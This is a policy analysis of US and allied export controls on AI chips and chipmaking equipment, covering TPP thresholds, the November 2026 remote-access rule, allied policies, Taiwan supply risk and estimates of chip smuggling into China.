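BIS dropped the link-speed limit in October 2023, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under control. To stop buyers from getting the same compute from a larger number of smaller, weaker chips, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP above 2,400 was controlled even at a modest density, and one with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 was controlled at a density of 3.2 or more.

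Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below US export-control thresholds. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,370, which is 1% below the 2,400 threshold, and its die measures about 814 square millimetres, for a performance density of 2.9. The H20 can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the H100 but has faster memory, so it was good at running trained models despite scoring low on the measures used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

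Before BIS's 2023 rule, Chinese companies were free to buy restricted chips through subsidiaries in other countries. The rule required a licence for sales of restricted chips to any company headquartered in China or another listed country, wherever the chips were going, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. It also extended licensing to several dozen more countries, many in the Middle East and Central Asia, to make resale harder.

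### Memory and foundries

A Chinese company that couldn't buy a finished accelerator could still design one and buy its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed off that supply. BIS set the limit low enough to cover all HBM then in production, and the foreign direct product rule extended it to memory that SK hynix and Samsung make in South Korea. The rule also added eight entries to the control list and revised eight others, mostly for memory and chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Samsung's Chinese customers stocked up in the weeks before the memory controls took effect.

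Another weakness was that a foundry often cannot tell whom it is working for. In October 2024 TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese chip designer.

In January 2025 BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made with a 16 nm or newer process is a restricted data-centre chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if a trustworthy packager confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The iPhone 13's processor has 15 billion, well under the limit, while an H100 has 80 billion.

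For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Designers from friendly countries can use a provisional "authorised" status. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* gave them until 31 December 2026 to apply for full approval.

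Counting transistors is a crude test, but a packager can do it without knowing the customer's plans. The test is also hard to cheat, because a powerful chip needs many transistors.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

By the end of 2024 a Chinese company could no longer lawfully buy an H100 in China or through a foreign subsidiary, but someone in a third country could buy one and resell it or rent it out. In its last week, the Biden administration responded by requiring a licence almost everywhere. The AI Diffusion Rule left about 18 close partners nearly free to buy, kept the ban on China, and capped sales to most other countries. The cap for a typical country was 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models.

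Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and governments subject to a cap had protested against it.

The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. This left companies unsure which older duties still applied, because the rule had rewritten existing provisions as well as adding new ones. One of the duties in doubt was the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed that this requirement had applied since November 2023, but only on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements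 Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) traces the confusion to the announcement of May 2025. For a year, exporters had some excuse for doubting whether a sale to a Chinese company's Singapore office was lawful.

### The H20, the H200 and the government's share

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

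Three months later the government reversed its decision. Under terms that became public in August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD would receive licences and give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. The government published no rule setting out the arrangement, and its legality was doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids fees for considering a licence application. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, 15% of which would be $7.5 million.

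In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. This was a larger concession because the H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. BIS now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Every chip in the table above qualifies except the B300, which exceeds both limits.

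Under the policy, sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales to American customers, measured by TPP, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they are shipped to China. The testing also solves a legal problem. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import it for the test, and the government can collect its 25% as a tariff on the import instead of a tax on the export.

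US approval did not quickly lead to sales. In February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s, but that Nvidia had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in. None of the changes that BIS lists in its November 2026 rule alters the January policy. Under US law, a Chinese company may therefore still buy H200s if BIS grants a licence, but the number it can get also depends on the Chinese government.

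### Renting chips abroad

A company in Beijing can train a model over the internet on accelerators in Malaysia, without any chip entering China. For years this was legal. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014. Under that interpretation, a data centre could rent out lawfully purchased chips to customers who were barred from buying them.

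BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre abroad that the seller knows will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Those countries number more than 20 and include Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of them. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

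"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s or 200 B300s, fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. That is little computing power for training a frontier model. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3×10^24 operations in 90 days, less than half a percent of the 5×10^26 that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4. Distillation needs far less. The same chips could train a 70-billion-weight model on 10 billion tokens of a better model's answers in about four hours.

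*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS adds together the compute of "linked" data centres, meaning those that share work and copy data as one system. If two sites in Malaysia each rent 500 H100s to a Chinese developer, each provides 7.9 million TPP and needs no licence on its own. If the sites are linked, their combined 15.8 million TPP requires one. A developer might try to rent from many unconnected sites and train across them with a method such as DiLoCo. BIS will have to decide whether sites that cooperate on a single training run would then count as linked.

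The rule also covers data centres that change customers. Suppose an operator in Brazil buys 5,000 H100s for local companies and a year later rents 2,000 of them to a developer in Shanghai. Although the chips stay in Brazil, US regulations treat a new use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", so the operator needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even to a later owner who took no part in the original sale. The operator also cannot rely on the usual exception for foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

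Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could mean they get no more chips.

BIS exempted recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for viewers, because it judged them less of a threat. The exemption may be hard to enforce. The same accelerators can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, so an operator would have to know what its customer runs as well as who the customer is.

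### Five countries and the foundries

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is. BIS considers these countries to present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports, which must be monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

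The requirements overlap, and some examples may help:

| Sale of H100s | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| To a data centre in Shenzhen | Yes, since October 2022 |
| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes, since November 2023 |
| To a Malaysian company in Malaysia with only local customers | Yes, since November 2026 |
| To an American company in Malaysia with only local customers | No, but the seller has to file reports |
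| To an American company in Malaysia that rents 1,000 to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, since November 2026 |
| To a German company in Germany that rents 500 to a Chinese AI developer | No, because 7.9 million TPP is under the limit |

BIS also warned governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system.

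The rule removes some of the ways foundries and packagers can overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is restricted. The change applies when the designer or its parent company is in a country to which exports of such chips require a licence. A designer in Singapore may therefore find it harder to get a chip made at TSMC than it did in October, even if BIS has no objection to the chip's purpose.

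BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but, as Morrison Foerster points out, kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. That legal claim had made the previous administration's caps possible. The Trump administration rejected the caps, then used licences to cover five of the countries where they would have applied.

### The arguments over the November rule

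In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) argued that it brings controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments, which is the best argument for it. A developer gets nearly the same use from an H100 in Malaysia as from one in Shenzhen, so a control that blocks sales but not rentals mostly changes where the chips are. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, made a similar case in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He called the rule an important step and said that the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of the B300, but US policy allows H200 sales to China.

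Rental also gives the US more control than sale does. A chip sold to a developer in Shenzhen keeps working for years even if US policy changes, while the operator of a data centre outside China can end a rental contract within weeks and can see a good deal about how its customer uses the chips. Approving sales of H200s to a Chinese developer but stopping it from renting the same chips in Singapore would be odd. Case-by-case review lets BIS avoid this result, but operators can't plan around decisions that BIS has not made.

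Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Operators can reply that they relied on BIS's own advice from 2009 and 2014. The firm also identifies the 12-million limit and the method of adding up linked sites as issues for companies to raise with BIS, which is taking comments until 19 January 2027. An operator with many sites may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which would leave some idle when demand shifts.

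Cloud companies in the five named countries also have a commercial complaint, because the rule gives their American competitors an advantage. A Malaysian company has to wait for a licence that an American one in the same industrial park does not need. BIS can defend the difference because American companies are easier for it to investigate and punish.

How the government made the rule has attracted criticism too. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. The scandal involved his relationship with a woman who had been an executive at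 the Singapore company Megaspeed. According to Stan, American officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Commerce issued an "interim final" rule, which allowed it to put all 132 pages into force without asking for comments first, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Acting quickly gives operators less time to stock up before a rule takes effect, as Samsung's customers did in 2024, but leaves more mistakes to correct afterwards.

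### Bills in Congress

Two pending bills would go further. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the 2018 Act, alongside exports. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it still needs Senate approval and the president's signature. The bill would matter even with the November rule in force, because BIS had to base that rule on shipments and transfers of chips abroad. The rule therefore does not obviously cover a Chinese company that rents H100s in Virginia, where no chip leaves the country. A statute would also be harder to challenge in court than a regulation that departs from BIS's earlier advice, and harder for a later administration to drop.

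The MATCH Act would give allied governments a deadline to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies, on the legal basis that the companies' machines contain American parts and technology. The Act's main targets are ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The Dutch and Japanese governments have so far kept the right to decide what those companies may sell.

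## What Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control

The United States makes no EUV machines, little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and few leading-edge wafers. To keep these from China, it needs the governments of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to restrict their own companies, or at least to accept American rules that do. All four have done much of what Washington wanted, though often later than it wished. Their disagreements with Washington grew in 2026, when it was pressing some of them to give up business in China and others to build factories in America.

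### The Netherlands

The Dutch government first restricted exports in 2019, when, after American lobbying, it let the licence lapse for an EUV machine that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had ordered. In September 2023 it also began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which Chinese foundries use to print fine patterns by repeated exposure. The United States then restricted two older models itself, which it could do because they contain American parts. A year later the Dutch government took over licensing for those two models, so that Dutch officials would again decide whether ASML could sell them.

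Chinese factories used the delay to stock up, and China accounted for 36% of ASML's sales in 2024. ASML expects that share to be about 20% this year, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. If total sales stay at the third quarter's €11.7 billion, that is about €2.3 billion a quarter. Losing those sales would probably hurt ASML less now than in most years, because it cannot make enough machines for its other customers.

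The current dispute is over the MATCH Act. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026), the act would give allies 150 days to align their controls before American rules applied to their toolmakers. The bill would stop ASML from selling immersion machines to China and from servicing those it has already delivered.

The ban on servicing lithography machines may matter more than the ban on selling them. Unlike an accelerator, which works for years without its maker's help, a lithography machine needs ASML's engineers, spare parts and software. Losing that support would gradually reduce what Chinese factories already produce, whereas a sales ban limits what they can add.

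The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Reuters reported that, if the bill passes, his government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

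That may happen soon. In July, lawmakers moved the MATCH Act and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval they needed agreed to attach three such bills, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

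American officials also doubt that the existing controls have held. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that an EUV machine might be running in China, which ASML denied (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

### Japan

Japanese companies make nearly all the tools that coat wafers with photoresist, most of the photoresist itself and about half of the world's wafers. In July 2023, nine months after the first American rules, Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition and etching. The rules do not name China, but they exempt most sales to 42 friendly countries and regions that do not include it.

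Japan had a lot to lose from tighter limits on exports to China. In mid-2024 China accounted for about half of the sales of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment. Chinese factories were buying older kinds of equipment in bulk, which Japan's export rules still allowed.

When BIS extended American controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had rules of their own. South Korea and Taiwan received no such exemption. The MATCH Act would end this arrangement by making an ally's exemption depend on closely copying the American rules.

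Japan has used its strength in materials much less. The 2023 list covers equipment but not ordinary photoresist or wafers. Cutting off photoresist would work faster than cutting off machines, because factories use it constantly and cannot store years of it, as it spoils within months. But it would also stop factories that make chips for cars and washing machines, and invite a much harsher Chinese response. Japan has another reason to be cautious, because it lost hydrogen fluoride sales in South Korea after 2019.

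### South Korea

SK hynix and Samsung supply most of the world's HBM, and no frontier developer could replace them. They also make more than 70% of the world's DRAM and 51% of its flash memory, according to US government figures cited in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026).

South Korea's own law mostly protects its technological lead. Companies need government approval to transfer "national core technologies" abroad, and these include advanced memory manufacturing. The United States made the rule that ended HBM sales to China, and the South Korean government went along with it.

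The two companies also depend on American export policy because they make so much of their memory in China. Samsung has made about 40% of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix about 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi. Both plants need American tools. In 2022 the United States exempted the companies from its equipment controls for one year, and in 2023 it made the exemption indefinite. In August 2025 it announced that the exemption would end that December, and it later issued approvals for 2026 only. Washington can therefore decide each year whether plants that make a large part of the world's memory can keep up with new technology.

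This uncertainty has already disrupted SK hynix's plans in the United States. Its subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory plants in New York State, partly with money from an expanded factory in Dalian, China. Lee reports that Washington, whose controls are meant to hold back Chinese production, did not grant licences for the Dalian equipment, so Solidigm dropped the New York plants. SK hynix is still building a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana, which should begin mass production in the second half of 2029.

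### Taiwan

TSMC earned 70.4% of the foundry industry's revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, forecasts a share of only 44% for 2026 because that figure uses a broader definition of the industry, which includes, for example, firms that design and manufacture their own chips.

Taiwan requires permits for exports of sensitive technology. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, almost five years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei under American rules. The listing still mattered because it applied to sales by Taiwanese companies that provide materials, plant construction and know-how.

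A second set of rules keeps TSMC's newest processes in Taiwan. Under the government's N-2 policy, plants abroad should be two generations behind those in Taiwan. TSMC's factory in Nanjing makes chips at 16 nm and older nodes, which are much older than the policy requires.

Taiwan's government has tried to use chips as leverage only once in recent years. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there. It suspended them two days later, when South Africa offered talks.

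Taiwan loses fairly few chip sales by restricting exports to China, since Chinese customers bring in only about a tenth of TSMC's revenue. It also depends on the United States for weapons and perhaps for its defence, so it is the least able of the four to refuse an American request.

### Tariffs, investment and Pax Silica

The United States wants its partners to stop supplying China. It also wants their companies to build factories in the United States, and it uses mainly tariffs to get them to do so. In a January 2026 deal, it cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and let chipmakers that build in the United States import a quota of chips free of any chip tariff. Taiwan promised $250 billion of direct investment by its companies and another $250 billion to bring over the rest of the supply chain, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional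 $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). TSMC then raised its planned investment in Arizona from $165 billion to $265 billion. It corrected President Trump's figure of $365 billion, which he gave at a ceremony in December, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

Taiwan has refused to go further. When Lutnick said he wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States, Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun called it impossible.

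South Korea is under similar pressure. In September, Lutnick said that chip companies producing in America would pay no duties and that others should expect them (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). In November, the US Trade Representative accused South Korea of using state support to build too many factories. The main example was a planned cluster in the southwest, to which Samsung and SK hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won (about $299 billion). The Trade Representative proposed a 15% tariff on Korean goods, rising to 25% if talks fail (Faisal, *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*, 2026).

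South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, replied that the world has too few chips, and the soaring price of memory in 2026 supports him. The American argument is about later years, when the new plants will be running, and the memory industry has often built too much after a boom. But a tariff now would raise the cost of memory chips, which American AI companies cannot get enough of.

Since 24 July, the United States has charged duties of 10 to 12.5% on many goods from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Hsiao (2026), *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*. The US government says it did so because the three and 57 other economies do too little to keep out products of forced labour.

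The more cooperative approach is Pax Silica, a group the US State Department launched in December 2025 to coordinate AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips. Japan and South Korea signed its declaration at the start, while Taiwan took part in the first meeting without signing. The Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the EU joined in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026).

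The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, so no member has to stop a sale because of it. Sjoerdsma travelled to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act the same month the Netherlands joined. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, calls Dutch membership an important addition but notes that the dispute over the bill remained. Pax Silica may make it easier for members to plan investments together, but each government still negotiates export controls with Washington separately.

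### If Taiwan stopped producing

A state can choose when to withhold chips, but no one would control when a disaster in Taiwan happened or whom it harmed. The United States has the most leverage over AI chips, but it would also lose the most supply in such a disaster, because American companies buy far more of TSMC's advanced output than Chinese companies do.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of a year's output. It assumed that the United States joined the fighting, Taiwan's chip exports stopped, the war disrupted shipping across the region, and trade between China and the West largely broke down. It estimated that a blockade without a war would cost 5% of a year's output.

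In 2022, the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity directly at risk, not counting the effects of sanctions or any military response. Up to $1.6 trillion of that was revenue that makers of electronics, cars and other products would lose in a year without Taiwanese chips.

Both estimates depend heavily on untested assumptions about what companies could do without those chips. They also predate most of the AI boom. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC (2026), up from about 41% in 2022.

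Frontier developers would get almost no new accelerators. They could keep running their models in existing data centres, but within a year or two failed chips would be hard to replace.

Earthquakes are more likely than a war, but so far they have done much less damage than a war would. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million), mostly in ruined wafers. Its epicentre was in Chiayi County, where TSMC is now building one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*). A stronger earthquake there could halt production of AI chips for several designers at once, even if it left the wafer factories intact.

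A blockade could disrupt Taiwan's chip production without physically damaging anything, because Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. It stores only about 11 days' supply of natural gas, which generates nearly half of its electricity.

### How much could come from elsewhere

TSMC does about 90% of the world's leading-edge chip manufacturing, and Samsung and Intel do the other 10% or so in plants outside Taiwan. TSMC originally planned its first Arizona factory for 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, about 7% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers that Epoch AI estimated for 2025. Together, these rough figures put about 17% of leading-edge capacity outside Taiwan. Apple has already claimed a good part of the Arizona output, with more than 100 million chips this year.

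Almost all AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so a blockade of the island would leave almost nowhere to package the processor dies made in Arizona.

These are TSMC's main advanced plants abroad, with dates from GeekRadar, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, and TrendForce:

| Plant | Process | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
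| Arizona, second | 3 nm | Building finished; production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | 2 nm and newer | Equipment due from September 2027; production by 2030 |
| Arizona, fifth | Not announced | TSMC broke ground on 4 December |
| Arizona, packaging | Advanced packaging | Early construction; no production date |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second | 3 nm | Production due in 2028 |

Yields at TSMC's first Arizona plant match those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. That answers an early doubt about whether TSMC could work as well abroad. The remaining problem is that each plant takes years to equip after the building is up.

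Forecasts of where advanced chips will be made in 2030 differ because they measure different things. Taiwan's economy ministry expects 85% of production below 5 nm to be in Taiwan and 15% in the United States, according to TrendForce (2026). Those shares total 100%, so the ministry evidently left out Samsung's plants in South Korea. SemiMedia reports that TrendForce itself expects the United States to have 28% of advanced capacity, up from the 22% it forecast in *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* (2025). TrendForce has usually counted everything from 16 nm down as advanced, which includes many chips that AI developers would not want.

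TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it is building 13 of this year's 25 new factories and packaging plants, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). Even on TrendForce's figures, losing Taiwan in 2030 would cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips.

### Whether chips protect Taiwan

Many Taiwanese leaders believe the chip industry makes an attack less likely. Tsai Ing-wen, then president, called it a "silicon shield" in 2021. China's factories use large numbers of Taiwanese chips, so Beijing would damage its own economy by invading. The United States and Japan need the chips too, which gives them a reason to defend the island. An invader also could not simply take over the factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that they would stop working without constant support from suppliers in Europe, Japan and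 the United States.

Sceptics reply that China's leaders see Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty and might accept an enormous economic loss. In their 2021 article *Broken Nest*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris judged the shield too unreliable and proposed strengthening it with a threat to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. That threat might also fail, because a government ready to fight a war over Taiwan has already put other goals ahead of the chips.

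Two American policies also weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield". Export controls already keep the best Taiwanese accelerators from China, so Beijing has less to lose in AI than it would under free trade. The Arizona plants reduce what the United States would lose, which is why some Taiwanese oppose them. That reduction will be small for years because so little of the production is moving.

The historical evidence that Taiwan's chip industry deters China from invading is weak. China did not invade in the decades before TSMC mattered, so something else was deterring it then and may still be. The loss of chip production would probably add to the damage of a war that would be very damaging anyway, but it would be unwise to rely on chips as more than an additional deterrent.

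### Nexperia and the cheap chip

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts that often cost a few cents each. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia. It feared that the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court suspended him within days.

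China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sent about 70% of its chips to China for packaging, the stage that turns wafers into usable parts. The Chinese government therefore had authority over most of Nexperia's packaging, even though the Dutch government had authority over its head office.

Carmakers began to run short of parts within weeks. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. Other companies make similar parts, but carmakers have to test and approve replacements first, and few had large stocks of such cheap parts. AI servers also need simple power components, so a similar shortage could delay a rack full of accelerators.

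China began allowing exports again in November, after a truce with the United States, and the Dutch government suspended its order. Nexperia remains divided. In late summer 2026 a Chinese court froze $318 million of its assets, though the company said its daily operations would continue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a rival supply chain in China, according to Li (2026) in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*. Wingtech rejects the claim.

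The Amsterdam court has since ordered Wingtech not to interfere, and the officials it appointed are looking for investors to buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the group, but they deny planning to divide the company.

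## How many restricted chips reach Chinese developers

Export controls give the United States little leverage if it cannot detect and stop breaches. Chinese developers buy some foreign accelerators under American licences, buy others from smugglers, and rent others in data centres abroad. Because renting was lawful until November 2026, much of the compute they obtained by getting around the controls was legal.

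Researchers count different chips together by converting them to H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's speed with eight-bit numbers by the speed of Nvidia's H100, so a B300 counts as about 2.5 and an H20 as 0.15. The measure leaves out memory, so it undervalues the H20 for running trained models.

In spring 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated the country's compute by source. It gave each estimate as a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

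| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, Chinese developers rented more than a third of their compute and got about a sixth from smugglers. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The match only weakly supports the first estimate, because the second involved even more guesswork, and its author concedes that both could be wrong.

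### Licensed sales

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licences to send 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million. BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies.

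EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark these chips "Approved, not shipped". If they were all H200s and all arrived, they would add about 880,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice what China had legally imported before. One decision by BIS could therefore add more compute than smugglers probably delivered in two years.

The effect on China's total is easy to overstate if the baseline is too narrow. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by over 250%. That implies a baseline of no more than about 356,000 H100-equivalents, so IAPS must have used a much narrower one than ChinaTalk did. Against ChinaTalk's total, the same chips would add about 31%.

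### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody has a full record of smuggled chips, so researchers start from known cases and estimate how many they have missed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) does this in two ways.

The first starts with chips that left lawful supply chains. Epoch AI listed indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It lowered the figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected cases. Its central estimate was that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the diversion, with a range of 10% to 80%. If, for example, 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%.

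The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

The diversion method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the resale method gave 700,000. Combining them produced a median of 660,000. Here it is beside ChinaTalk's estimate and an earlier one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), by Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*:

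| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS approach for its resale method. The estimates also depend on a few large cases. Two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the compute on Epoch AI's list. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

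In that case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. They explicitly allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list. An exception is the much smaller Hao Global case, where a plea deal covers 1,776 H100-equivalents that apparently reached China.

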